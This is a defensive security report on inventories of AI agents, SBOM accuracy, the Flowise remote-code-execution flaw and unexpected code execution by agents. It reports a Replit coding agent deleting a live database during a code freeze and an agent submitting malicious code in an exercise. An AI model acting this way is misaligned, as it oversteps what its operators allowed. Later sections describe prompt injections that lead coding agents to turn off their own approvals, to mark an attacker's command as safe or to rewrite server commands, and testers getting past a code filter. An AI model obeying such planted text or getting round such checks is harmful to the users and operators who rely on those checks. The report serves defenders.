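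The survey is not fully independent, because Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for it and helped write the questions. The press release's headline, that 82 per cent of enterprises "have" unknown agents, also overstates the result. Respondents reported agents they had already found, and some may have been confident because they had searched. The survey shows that such discoveries are common, but it doesn't measure how many agents a typical company misses. The best independent measurement comes from Canale and Soulis, but it covers only how often one scanner misses an agent on one laptop.

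Only 21 per cent of the survey's respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show why retirement matters. Let X be the number of unapproved scripts, tools and automations in a company. Next month's number is

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ.

Here δ is the share of unapproved items that the company retires each month, φ is the share that are themselves agents, and σ is the number of new items that each of those agents creates a month. A is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, and ρ is the number of items each of them creates a month. If σφ is larger than δ, the total grows exponentially. Suppose σφ is 0.10 and ρ is 0.5. The total then grows exponentially if the company retires 5 per cent of its unapproved items a month, but levels off at ten items per employee who uses unapproved agents if it retires 15 per cent. These values are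 only illustrations. The researchers know of no measurement of σ, and real growth would run into limits that the model leaves out. Still, a company can't deliberately retire something it hasn't found, so it needs to keep searching.

### Reading an agent's code and asking its servers

Once Brackwater knows about an agent, it can look for components missing from the inventory by reading the agent's source code without running it (static analysis). Wang and colleagues' program, AgentFlow, does this in three steps.

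AgentFlow first looks for 143 constructs from the five frameworks, such as a line that creates an agent or marks a function as a tool. It traces each name back to its definition, so if the support agent's list of tools includes "refund", it looks for the function or remote server that the name refers to. Next, it connects each agent to its model, prompt, tools and memory, and records any approval that a tool requires. Finally, it connects agents that hand work to each other or share a memory.

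The connections in the resulting graph show which components belong to an agent, what the agent can start, and where information can travel. To produce a bill of materials, AgentFlow lists the components that belong to each agent. The graph shows what the code allows, so it may include a tool that the agent has never used.

Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with three other generators on 100 programs. AgentFlow completed 98 of them and produced 2,295 components and 1,008 relationships. Cisco's generator produced 141 components and 22 relationships. Trusera's produced 3,615 entries, more than AgentFlow, but none was an agent, a prompt or a tool. AgentFlow therefore records more of what makes up an agent, but its completion rate does not measure how many entries were correct.

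A second test gives better evidence of accuracy. AgentFlow searched all 5,399 programs for places where text in a prompt could influence a powerful tool, and reported such risks in 238. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its reports by hand and judged 73 to be real. In another 25, AgentFlow had traced a valid path, but the tool at the end was fairly harmless, such as a read-only database query, so its paths were right in 98 of the 100 reports. The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The main causes were custom code around a tool and tools that the program attached while running.

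AgentFlow reads only Python programs that use one of the five frameworks it supports. Brackwater could use it on the support agent if that agent's framework is among them, but not on the coding agent or the invoice agent, whose kit isn't supported.

Static analysis can show that the support agent connects to a remote email server, but not which tools that server offers today. MCP's standard tools/list request returns descriptions of a running server's tools. agent-bom can send this request and compare the response with the tools in the agent's settings, but it never calls a tool. The comparison can reveal a tool that the supplier added after Brackwater released the agent.

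The answer is only as reliable as the server, since a hostile one could give a scanner a shorter list than it gives an agent. Querying a server can also be risky, because many local MCP servers run only when a client starts them, so a scanner has to run the server's code to query it. Brackwater should read an unfamiliar local server's code before running it, or start the server on an isolated machine.

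agent-bom brings several of these searches together. It reads the settings of more than twenty AI tools, along with packages, skills and instruction files, and writes its results in CycloneDX or SPDX. In instruction files such as AGENTS.md, agent-bom looks for install commands and the names of MCP servers. Its basic command covers only the folder where the user runs it, so a scan of one project is not a scan of the laptop. The documentation warns that "incomplete evidence is not a clean result", and the package's page gives no figure for how many components it typically misses.

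### How accurate SBOM generators are

Most entries in an agent's record may be ordinary packages. Brackwater's invoice agent has 212, which a firm would normally list with an SBOM generator. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tested three free generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They made a fresh lock file for each project and measured how many of the project's packages each generator listed.

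| Generator | JavaScript packages listed | Rust packages listed |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |

Syft and Trivy did badly on JavaScript mainly because they leave out development dependencies, the packages programmers need to build and test software. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program uses and none of the 4,930 development packages. However, Syft does include development packages in projects that use two other JavaScript installers, Yarn and pnpm, and a bug in Trivy causes it to include some as well.

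Leaving out development packages is a poor choice for a coding agent, which runs packages such as the test runner on the developer's laptop. It is reasonable for a finished product, because customers never run them.

The results were much worse when Prado and colleagues removed the lock files. Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, which a careless reader could take to mean that the software has no dependencies. For JavaScript, cdxgen installed the packages to identify them, and usually came close to the full list. For Rust, it read only the project's own list of requirements, and its coverage fell to 3.2 per cent. Even with a lock file, Syft and Trivy recorded none of the hashes that CISA asks for.

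The study covered popular GitHub projects and excluded packages that a program fetches while running. Coding agents often install packages this way, so coverage for agents may be lower.

Other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond these two languages. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that two generators, cdxgen and gh-sbom, were only 32.83 per cent consistent in the Python packages they detected, although both did well against a list of known dependencies. Longer lists can also be less accurate. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), GitHub's generator listed more Python and Java components than Microsoft's, but it missed more real components and listed more wrong ones.

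These differences affect the search for vulnerabilities. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a test in which nine scanners examined the same application and reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies. This is partly because nobody has settled what a complete list would contain. According to *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026), some earlier researchers had no agreed baseline for which components to document, so they could only compare generators with each other. Brackwater should decide for itself whether development packages belong in its records and, if they do, choose a generator that includes them.

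### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

A company can use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many agents both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose a company larger than Brackwater finds 300 agents by scanning machines and 200 by searching network logs, and 150 agents appear in both lists. The scan found 150 of the 200 agents in the logs, or 75 per cent. If it also found 75 per cent of all the company's agents, then the total is 300 / 0.75 = 400. In general, if the two methods find n₁ and n₂ agents and m appear in both, the estimated total is

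N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 300 × 200 / 150 = 400.

The company has found 300 + 200 − 150 = 350 different agents, which leaves about 50 of the estimated 400 undiscovered. Chance alone could put the true total between about 375 and 425.

The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that an agent in the network logs is no more likely than any other agent to turn up in the machine scan. This is unlikely, because both methods find well-known products easily and rely on lists of known AI services. Both would probably miss an agent that uses an unlisted relay, or a script that runs a small model on a laptop for a few seconds.

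Suppose the company really has 600 agents. Of these, 400 are well-known products, and the two methods find them independently. The other 200 are home-made scripts that neither method can find.

| | Well-known products | Home-made scripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that exist | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Found by the machine scan | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Found in the network logs | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Found by both | 150 | 0 | 150 |
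| Found by neither | 50 | 200 | 250 |

The company would see the same three numbers, 300, 200 and 150, and would again estimate a total of 400. That total is correct for well-known products, but the company would have missed 250 agents instead of 50.

The estimate can also be too high. If one method mostly finds agents on laptops and the other mostly finds agents in the cloud, few will appear in both lists. With an overlap of only 10, the same formula would give a total of 6,000. The overlap will also be too small if one list has an entry for each copy of an agent and the other has an entry for each product, because the company will fail to match entries for the same agent.

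A company can check whether both search methods miss the same kinds of agent by planting harmless test agents, much as Canale and Soulis did. It could put ten home-made scripts on different laptops, without telling the people who run the searches, and see how many each method finds. If neither method finds any of them, the company should treat 50 as an estimate of the well-known products it has missed, and look for the scripts another way.

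## How an inventory shows which agents a known vulnerability affects

When a supplier announces a serious flaw in one of its products, a firm with a good inventory can quickly list every agent that contains the product. That list is usually much longer than the list of agents an attacker could harm. The firm will waste days on agents that aren't at risk if it treats every entry as an emergency, but if it shortens the list by guesswork, it may leave a vulnerable agent running.

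Four claims about an agent and a flaw are easy to confuse:

- The component is present: its files are part of the agent.
- Its version is affected: the agent's copy is one that contains the flaw.
- The flawed code is loaded: a running process could execute it.
- An attacker can reach it: someone outside can send the input that triggers the flaw.

A known vulnerability exposes an agent only if the agent contains the affected component, the installed version is vulnerable, the vulnerable code is loaded, and an attacker can reach that code. An accurate inventory can establish the first two conditions. To establish the other two, Brackwater also needs to know what is running and how network settings, logins and permissions limit access.

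### A critical flaw in Flowise

Flowise is an open-source program for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen. The Custom MCP box connects an agent to an MCP server. The user enters the server's settings as text, and until September 2025 Flowise converted that text into structured data by running it as JavaScript. MITRE's *Flowise has Remote Code Execution vulnerability* (2025), the entry in the public CVE catalogue, explains that this code ran with the Flowise server's full privileges and could start programs and access files. The flaw, CVE-2025-59528, has a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

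Flowise's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6. They published an advisory on GitHub on September 15, 2025, according to a copy in GCVE's *Flowise has Remote Code Execution vulnerability* (2025). The CVE entry followed on September 22, so a firm that searched only by CVE number would have started looking for affected agents a week late.

The first known attacks came more than six months later, in April 2026, when VulnCheck, a company that tracks the exploitation of vulnerabilities, detected attempts from a single Starlink IP address. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* reports that this was the third Flowise flaw that attackers had exploited. VulnCheck also counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise installations on the public internet, but according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs*,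 nobody knows how many of them run a vulnerable version.

CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and many firms use it to decide what to fix first. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-59528* (2026) dates the confirmed exploitation of the Flowise flaw to April 10 and notes that CISA's catalogue did not yet include it. A firm that waited for CISA to list the flaw before fixing it would have left its Flowise servers vulnerable while attackers were already exploiting it.

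### From an advisory to an agent

To match an advisory to its agents, Brackwater has to turn the product's name into an identifier, compare version numbers, and look up which agents contain a match; any of these steps can fail.

A common identifier is the package URL, which combines a registry, a name and a version, as in pkg:npm/flowise@3.0.5. Programs can compare these identifiers exactly, but this works only if everyone uses the same name for the same code. Flowise publishes its code as several packages. The GitHub advisory and GitLab's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) name the main one, flowise, while Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting flowise-components package* (2025) names flowise-components, which contains the flawed function. A scanner that relied on GitHub's advisory would have missed the flaw in an agent built with flowise-components alone.

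Copied code has no identifier. The flawed function is only a few lines long, so a developer could easily have pasted it into another program, which would then have the flaw but no package called Flowise. Searching that program's source code for the function's name might find the copy, unless the developer had renamed the function.

Even if Brackwater uses the right name, the answer depends on which database it consults. The table includes an older Flowise vulnerability, CVE-2025-55346, from OSV's *Flowise vulnerable to RCE via Dynamic function constructor injection* (2025). It has a different number but concerns the same function and web address on the server.

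| Record | Package | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, CVE-2025-59528 | Flowise | 3.0.5 only |
| GCVE, copy of GitHub's advisory | flowise | 3.0.5 only |
| GitLab | flowise | 3.0.5 only |
| Snyk | flowise-components | From 2.2.7-patch.1 up to, but not including, 3.0.6 |
| OSV, CVE-2025-55346 | flowise | All versions up to 2.2.7-patch.1 |

Snyk lists version 3.0.3 as affected, but neither of the two GitHub advisories covers it. Snyk is very probably right, because the same flawed function was in the code before and after that version. SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution (CVE-2025-59528)* gives the same range as Snyk. The official record most likely lists only 3.0.5 because the finder tested that version.

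In the numbering scheme that npm packages follow, a hyphen marks a trial release that comes before the finished one. A scanner would therefore place 2.2.7-patch.1 before 2.2.7, although the name suggests a later correction. An agent with plain 2.2.7 would then fall just outside OSV's range.

Sometimes an inventory lists no version to compare. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 50 open-source SBOMs in which two fifths lacked version information. Brackwater should treat a component without a version as possibly affected until someone has checked it. A version number can also cause a false alarm, for example if a firm has repaired the function in its own copy of 3.0.5 without changing the number.

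Hosted services pose a different problem because customers normally cannot see which version they are using. Many flaws in these services never get a CVE, because the supplier repairs them for everyone at once. Another Flowise flaw, which let an attacker reset any user's password, did get one. Intruder's *CVE-2025-58434* (2025) reports that the flaw affected Flowise's cloud service as well as copies customers ran themselves. If a Brackwater agent had been on the cloud service, Brackwater would have had to ask Flowise when it repaired the flaw there and whether anyone had exploited it.

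The last step is to search the inventory for agents that contain the vulnerable package. The search has to include packages inside other components, such as those in the invoice agent's copy of Claude Code, and it can find them only if the SBOM generator listed them.

### Sixty agents, four exposed

Suppose Brackwater's departments use Flowise to build 60 small agents, each on its own copy of the server. The IT department then reads about CVE-2025-59528.

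| Claim | Agents | Evidence | Why the others drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowise is present | 60 | Inventory | |
| The version is affected | 25 | Version numbers, compared with the wider range | 35 run version 3.0.6 or later |
| The flawed code is loaded | 12 | List of running processes | 13 are trials that somebody stopped but never deleted |
| An attacker can reach it | 4 | Firewall settings, and a test from outside | 8 accept requests only from the office network |

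If only 9 of the 25 affected agents ran version 3.0.5, a scanner that used the official record would report those 9 and miss the other 16. All four exposed agents could be among those 16.

Any running copy of an affected Flowise version should count as having the vulnerable code loaded, even if none of its agents use a Custom MCP box. The demonstration in OSV's advisory installs Flowise and sends a single request to the server, without building an agent.

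"Outside input" needs similar care because the attack on Flowise is a request to the server's programming interface, so it can affect an agent that never chats with customers. An agent that only summarises internal reports is exposed if its server is on the open internet. The server may require an access token, but Brackwater should not rely on that for protection. The developers state in their advisory that an attacker needs a token, but the severity score in the same advisory is based on an attacker needing no privileges, and OSV's demonstration on an older version sends no token.

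Brackwater should take the four exposed agents offline or update them the same day, and check whether anyone has already broken in. The eight on the office network come next, because they could be reached by an attacker who controls any laptop there or by a coding agent that obeys a hidden instruction. The 13 stopped agents are safe until somebody restarts them, so Brackwater should delete or update them.

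The other 35 agents don't have this flaw, but they may have a newer one. DevGuard's *GHSA-g32j-mmxr-gfq5* (2026), an advisory from August 4, describes a remote code execution flaw in every version of Flowise before 3.1.3. An agent last updated in 2025, to version 3.0.6, would be affected. Brackwater should update all its agents to at least 3.1.3 and repeat the search whenever a new advisory appears.

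### Reachability analysis and VEX

Reachability analysis is a search for a path from an attacker's input to the flawed code, for example by following function calls through the source code. In their advisory, the developers trace such a path through Flowise in six steps: the web address that accepts the request, the code that receives it, the service that finds the right box, the box's own code, a step that fills in variables, and the function that runs the text.

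The request names the box and the operation to run, so the server has to look both up when the request arrives. A program that follows only direct function calls could stop at this lookup, as it can with an agent's tools, and wrongly report the function as unreachable.

Another way is to monitor the agent and record which code runs. This can prove that the agent uses the flawed code, but it can't prove that an attacker can't reach it. In Flowise, the flawed function normally runs when someone sets up a Custom MCP box, so months of monitoring a finished agent might never record it, even though one request from an attacker would trigger it.

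Suppliers can publish the results of such analysis as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statements. A VEX statement names a product and a vulnerability and gives one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier that chooses "not affected" should give a reason. CISA's five standard reasons are that the component is absent, that the flawed code is absent, that nothing executes the code, that an attacker cannot control it, and that built-in protections already block the attack.

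Suppose a date library inside Claude Code has a serious flaw in a function that Claude Code never calls. Customers who search their SBOMs would find the library and ask Anthropic about it. If Anthropic published a VEX statement saying that the flaw doesn't affect Claude Code, their scanners could drop the warning automatically. This could save a lot of work. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95 per cent of vulnerabilities in components listed on an SBOM can't be exploited in the finished product, but they don't explain how it was calculated.

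A supplier cannot know how each customer has set up its network, so no statement from Flowise's developers could have separated Brackwater's four exposed agents from the other eight. Brackwater can write VEX statements about its own agents. It should mark the 13 stopped ones as "affected" and add the planned repair, because "not affected" would become false if someone restarted them. VEX covers only vulnerabilities that have an identifier.

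### Two studies that add runtime evidence

Radanliev and colleagues built a system that writes VEX statements automatically from a bill of materials and a record of what the agent did. It marks an agent "affected" only if the vulnerable component is present, monitoring showed that the conditions for an attack occurred, and the agent's restrictions would allow the attack. Suppose exploiting a flaw in a web library requires an outgoing connection. The system reports "not affected" if the network rules block outgoing connections and monitoring shows none, but "affected" if the agent does make them.

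The test set had about 10,000 component entries. Of these, 62 per cent came from real software, and the researchers generated the rest. Matching the entries with vulnerability databases gave 6,120 cases, of which 41 per cent counted as affected. The baseline matched components with known vulnerabilities in the ordinary way, without runtime evidence.

| Measure | Baseline | With runtime evidence |
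|---|---|---|
| Precision: the share of "affected" verdicts that were correct | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall: the share of affected cases found | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1: a combination of the two | 0.78 | 0.93 |

F1 can be checked from the other two figures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.96 × 0.92 / (0.96 + 0.92) ≈ 0.94.

The reported F1 of 0.93 is close enough to the value implied by the published precision and recall. A precision of 0.955 and a recall of 0.915 would round to the published values and give an F1 just under 0.935, which rounds to 0.93. The researchers also averaged their results over five rounds of testing, which can shift the last digit. The baseline's F1 is likewise 0.01 lower than its precision and recall imply.

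The paper's claim about false positives, which are wrong "affected" verdicts, is less consistent with its other figures. The paper reports that runtime evidence cut them by 37 per cent in medium-sized systems and 42 per cent in large ones. But if 41 per cent of the 6,120 cases were affected, the precision and recall figures imply about 902 false positives for the baseline and about 96 for the new system, a cut of 89 per cent. A 42 per cent cut would have left about 523 false positives and a precision of only 0.82. The percentages may come from a different calculation, but the paper doesn't describe one.

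The paper's breakdown of the improvement has a similar problem. It attributes about 9 percentage points of precision to the longer bill of materials, 12 to 15 to runtime monitoring and 6 to 8 to the agent's restrictions. Adding these gains to the baseline's 71 per cent gives a precision of 98 to 103 per cent, which is higher than the reported 96 per cent, and precision cannot exceed 100 per cent.

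The labeling method matters more than these discrepancies. The researchers had no independent record of which vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit, so they labeled the cases with their own three-part rule. They then trained a model on the same kinds of evidence that the rule uses and measured how well it reproduced the labels. The precision of 0.96 therefore measures agreement with the rule, and the baseline was bound to do worse because it lacked that evidence. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as a sign of feasibility, not of accuracy in real deployments.

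A panel of 12 specialists reviewed 250 of the system's statements, and in 86 per cent of sampled cases they found the high-priority warnings more useful than the low-priority ones. This suggests that the system sorts warnings sensibly, but it doesn't show how often a "not affected" verdict is wrong.

For Brackwater, a wrong "not affected" is the most dangerous mistake, and the system is more likely to make it when evidence is missing. When the researchers tested this by deleting between 10 and 30 per cent of the monitoring records, the rule tended towards "not affected". They call this conservative, and it does reduce false alarms, but a security team would normally want the system to default to "affected". If no one had attacked a Flowise server during the monitoring period, the system could well have reported "not affected" for a flaw with a severity of 10.

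The system's ranking of warnings could have made this worse, because it gives low priority to any vulnerability with an EPSS score below 20 per cent. EPSS is a public estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Snyk's page on the Flowise flaw, which still described the exploit as a proof of concept, gave a score of 0.53 per cent. The flaw would therefore have had low priority even on a server where monitoring had recorded the function in use, at least until CISA added it to its catalogue or the score reached 20 per cent.

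*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, describes a system that handles missing evidence better by marking inconclusive or conflicting records "under investigation". The system also separates "affected but mitigated" from "affected and in need of review", so a reader can see that a flaw is present even when something blocks it. When the researchers switched off runtime monitoring, the system missed components that programs loaded late. However, the system's "agents" are fixed decision rules, and the workloads were statistical analyses in controlled research environments, so the study provides little evidence about agents in which a model chooses the actions.

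Neither study settles whether the method would work at a firm like Brackwater. A test would need agents in ordinary use, incomplete monitoring, and people who try to exploit each flaw and record whether they succeed. Until someone runs such a test, Brackwater can use runtime evidence to decide which agents to repair first, but it shouldn't treat a lack of activity as a reason to leave a flaw unrepaired.

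### Flaws that no database lists

All these methods begin with a published vulnerability. Some flaws get no CVE, as happened with Plugin4Shell, and a malicious release may never get one either. Most importantly, these methods can't detect undiscovered flaws, which someone has to find by examining the code itself.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ClawAudit, a tool that searches the source code of agents that run on a user's own machine. It looks for risky patterns in five areas: how the agent builds prompts, runs tools and skills, isolates them, uses the network, and checks who is making a request. One such pattern is outside text that reaches a command without any check, much like the flaw in Flowise.

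The researchers collected 446 published advisories about OpenClaw's source code and split them by date. They used the earlier 229 to write their rules for two existing code scanners: Semgrep, which looks for patterns in the code, and CodeQL, which can also follow data from one function to another. They tested the rules on the later 217, which they collected only after the rules were finished.

| Scanner | Flaws found with its standard rules | Flaws found with ClawAudit's rules |
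|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% (47 of 217) | 66.8% (145 of 217) |
| CodeQL | 13.8% (30 of 217) | 75.1% (163 of 217) |

Dividing the advisories by date makes this a fairly demanding test, because the rules' writers had not seen the later flaws. The rules did less than 4 percentage points worse on the later advisories than on the earlier ones. But both sets came from OpenClaw, whose developers may repeat the same kinds of mistakes, so the rules could do worse on another agent. Even the better scanner missed 54 of the 217 flaws.

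These percentages also leave out false alarms, so a useless scanner that flagged every line of code would still find every flaw. When Zhang and colleagues ran their rules on current code, precision was low, and they conclude that the warnings need substantial manual triage, in which a person checks whether each one is real. If a scan of one agent gave 500 warnings, 20 of them real, and each took 15 minutes to check, triage would take 125 hours. Brackwater would struggle to spend that long on every agent and every update, though a harness vendor or a large firm might manage it. The researchers suggest that anyone who wants to rely on the rules in production first add a filter that considers what the code means.

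If Brackwater confirmed a flaw this way, it could use its inventory before any CVE existed. It would report the flaw to the developers, record the hash of the flawed file, and search for that hash in its other agents.

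## What makes code execution by an agent unexpected

A shell that starts for no obvious reason on a web server is a strong sign of an attack, but Brackwater's coding agent starts shells all day to run tests and install packages. Many developers also let such agents run commands without approval, according to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, so often nobody reads a command before it runs. Brackwater needs a standard to compare these commands with before it can call one unexpected.

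### OWASP's definition

OWASP's list of agent risks includes Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05). Velida's *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* summarises this risk as "unexpected or adversarial execution of code" that leads to the compromise of a host or container, persistence, or a sandbox escape. A container is an isolated environment with its own files in which a program runs. Persistence means that an attacker's code stays on the machine and can start again later. Protecting against these outcomes requires measures in the operating system as well as rules about which tools an agent may use.

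The word "or" in that definition means that code can be unexpected even without an attack. The definition doesn't specify whose expectations count, but OWASP's advice on prevention suggests that the operator's do. Velida quotes OWASP as telling firms to require human approval for runs with elevated privileges and to "keep an allowlist for auto-execution under version control". An allowlist records which commands the operator approved in advance.

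*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, assigns the category ASI05 when code or a command reaches a path that "should not have been executable". That criterion fits the Flowise flaw, in which a settings box ran text as JavaScript, but it fits an attack through a coding agent's shell tool less well, because that tool exists to execute commands.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an audit rule with three conditions: a tool received a dangerous command, the command came from untrusted material "rather than explicit user authorization", and the command affected the system. An auditor who followed this rule would miss harmful code that the model wrote without outside prompting.

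### Permission, request and habit

Brackwater, the operator, could judge a command against what it has allowed, what the user asked for, or what the agent usually does. The table applies each standard to three cases.

| Case | What the operator allowed | What the user asked for | What the agent usually does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent installs a date library that a test needs | Expected, if Brackwater allows installations from that registry | Expected, as a step towards fixing the test | Expected |
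| The agent runs a test file from a stranger's project, and the file reads saved passwords | Unexpected, if Brackwater allows outside code only where it can't reach passwords | Unclear, because the developer did ask for the tests | Expected, because the command looks the same as always |
| The agent deletes a live database, with no attacker involved | Unexpected, if changes to live data need approval | Unexpected | Depends on its earlier database work |

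The first case is harmless only if the library is harmless. If the package had been one of August's malicious keyv releases, the agent would have run the same command, and Brackwater would have authorised the installation but not the credential theft that followed. Brackwater therefore has to apply its standard to every program that starts and to what that program opens, as well as to the agent's own command.

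As the second case shows, we can learn little from a developer's request about whether code execution was expected. Developers rarely list the steps needed to get the result they want, and they can ask for things they have no authority to approve, such as running a stranger's program with access to the payroll.

Something close to the third case happened in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite it as an example of rogue agents, their category ASI10. No attacker directed the Replit agent, or the agent that submitted malicious code to a real project during AISI's exercise. The Replit agent's account was technically able to delete the data, but that does not mean the agent was permitted to. If an operator has never written a rule about live data, an investigator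 cannot use the operator's own standard to judge whether a deletion was permitted, and has to rely on what the user said.

A departure from an agent's past behaviour is a poor definition of unexpected code execution. A new agent has no past behaviour to compare against, an update can change an existing agent's behaviour overnight, and an attacker's package installation doesn't stand out if the agent installs packages every day. Still, this definition requires no written rules and can reveal attacks that nobody foresaw.

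The operator's permission is the best of the three standards, because it applies whether the code came from an attacker, a supplier or the model itself. It requires someone to write down what each agent may run, with which data and where. This is easy for an agent with a narrow job. Velida's own agent answers questions about health data with twelve read-only tools and can't start other programs, so any new process would be unexpected. Brackwater's invoice agent never needs to compile a program, so a rule against compiling wouldn't interfere with its work. The coding agent needs a longer rule. For example, it may run the test runner and install packages from an approved list, but only inside a sandbox without saved passwords.

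### Related terms

Security reports often use several other terms for the same incident.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution | An outsider makes a machine run code of the outsider's choosing | A request to a Flowise server runs as JavaScript |
| Command injection | A program builds a command from outside text, and part of that text runs as a further command | A file name contains a symbol that starts a second command |
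| Tool misuse | An agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | The support agent refunds ten orders |
| Sandbox escape | Code gets out of the boundary that should confine it | A test in a sandbox reads a file that the sandbox should hide |
| Unexpected code execution | Code runs that the operator did not authorise for that task | The invoice agent starts compiling a program |

Remote code execution is a result and command injection is one way to achieve it, so one attack can involve both. Unexpected code execution is broader because it includes code run through the model's own mistakes, without an attacker. It can also happen entirely inside a sandbox.

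Unexpected code execution can be hard to distinguish from tool misuse. In an invented example from Snyk's *Unexpected code execution (RCE)*, a repair agent opens a customer's attachment, finds what looks like a diagnostic command, and runs it. The command also downloads and starts an attacker's script. The shell tool worked as intended, and a list of permitted tools would have allowed the call. Snyk still counts this as unexpected code execution because the agent ran a stranger's text as a command. When an agent is misled into issuing a refund, by contrast, the harm comes from an ordinary use of the refund tool, and no new code runs.

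Snyk also distinguishes supply-chain risk from remote code execution by whether the malicious code has run. A malicious package on a Brackwater laptop is a supply-chain problem as soon as it arrives, and it becomes a code execution problem when its install script starts.

### Routes from text to running code

The most direct route to unexpected execution is code that the agent writes. An agent that answers questions about sales figures may write a short program for each question and run it immediately. Anyone who can influence the question, or the data the model reads, may influence the program.

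Install scripts are a second route, and attackers have evaded scanners that look for them. In June 2026, a worm called Miasma spread through 57 malicious npm packages. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026), the packages hid the trigger in binding.gyp, a file of build instructions, so that scanners checking only install scripts would miss it.

A script can also fetch new packages each time it runs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes skills whose scripts list the packages they need without exact versions. uv, a Python package installer, then downloads suitable versions when the script runs, without notifying the user. A reviewer who checks the skill at installation can't find a malicious version that is released later. The model may not detect the change either, because the harness normally passes it only the script's output.

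Loading a saved object can run code too. Programs often save data to a file and rebuild it later. In some formats, including Python's pickle, the file can specify functions that the program calls while rebuilding the data. An agent that loads a stranger's pickle file can run the stranger's code without issuing any command. Formats such as JSON store only data, so reading them with an ordinary parser avoids this problem.

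Templates carry a similar risk. A template is text with blanks, such as a reply with a blank for the customer's name. Some template programs evaluate expressions, so a blank may contain a small calculation. If Brackwater's support agent fills a blank with a customer's message, the message stays text, but if the agent makes the message part of the template itself, the program may execute any expressions in it.

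In the last route, an agent edits a settings file, which causes a program to start later. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, found a coding agent that kept its list of MCP servers in a file in the project folder, together with the shell command that starts each server. The agent could change this file without asking, so text on a web page could lead it to replace one of the commands. The attacker's command would not run until the agent next started the server, perhaps during an unrelated task.

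Miasma used the same kind of delay. SafeDep reports that on June 3 the worm added a commit labelled as a dependency update to five GitHub projects. The commit planted a 4.3-megabyte program, set it to start automatically, and updated no dependencies.

### Why filtering generated code failed

PandasAI is a Python library that lets people ask questions about their data in ordinary language. It sends the question to a model, receives Python code and runs it. The library's developers knew this was risky, so they made the library filter the generated code for dangerous operations before running it.

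NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's own security testers, while reviewing an internal analytics tool, got past its filter on model-generated code. The filter allowed certain well-known data libraries, which had loaded other libraries, including some that can start programs. The generated code could reach those through the allowed libraries. The testers also encoded parts of their code to avoid detection. With a suitably worded question, they could make the model write code that ran commands on the machine. The vulnerability is now listed as CVE-2024-12366.

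The repairs took a long time. An outside researcher had publicly reported a problem in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. The maintainers released a first fix that July and confirmed in November that it stopped NVIDIA's original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent them a new one that worked despite the fix. The CVE followed in February 2025.

A filter has to recognise every way of writing a dangerous operation, because an attacker needs only one that it misses. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it will ever do a particular thing. A filter must therefore block some harmless code or let some harmful code through, and a strict one would make a data-analysis library useless.

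PandasAI's maintainers later added a check that uses a model to assess whether the code is safe, and an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA considers the check open to the same kind of evasion and recommends the container. NVIDIA also makes a toolkit for running agents' code in sandboxes, but its argument doesn't depend on that product. Developers have to choose to use the container, so an up-to-date copy of PandasAI may still run code outside one.

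A container can keep generated code away from the rest of the machine, but the code still needs the data it is supposed to analyse. If that data includes customers' addresses and the container has internet access, malicious code could send the addresses out without escaping the container.

### Eight coding agents in 2025

The literature review *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found only three papers on the security of agents that run code, and it calls this the most critical gap in the field.

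In one of the broadest tests, Lee and colleagues examined eight widely used coding agents. They intercepted the messages between the agents and their models, sent prompts that triggered each kind of tool, and inspected the agents' code where they could. They found 15 security issues. By combining these, they could run commands of their choice through five of the agents and steal files from anywhere on the user's machine through four. None of these attacks needed the user's approval, but they did require the user to do something ordinary, such as have the agent read a web page or open a project.

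In most cases the makers had provided an approval step, and the attacks got around it:

- One agent kept the switch for approvals in a settings file inside the project. A web page could tell the agent to turn approvals off, which needed no approval because the agent could edit project files freely, and then to run a command.
- Another let the model mark each command as needing approval or not. Instructions hidden in a file name told the model to mark the attacker's command as safe.
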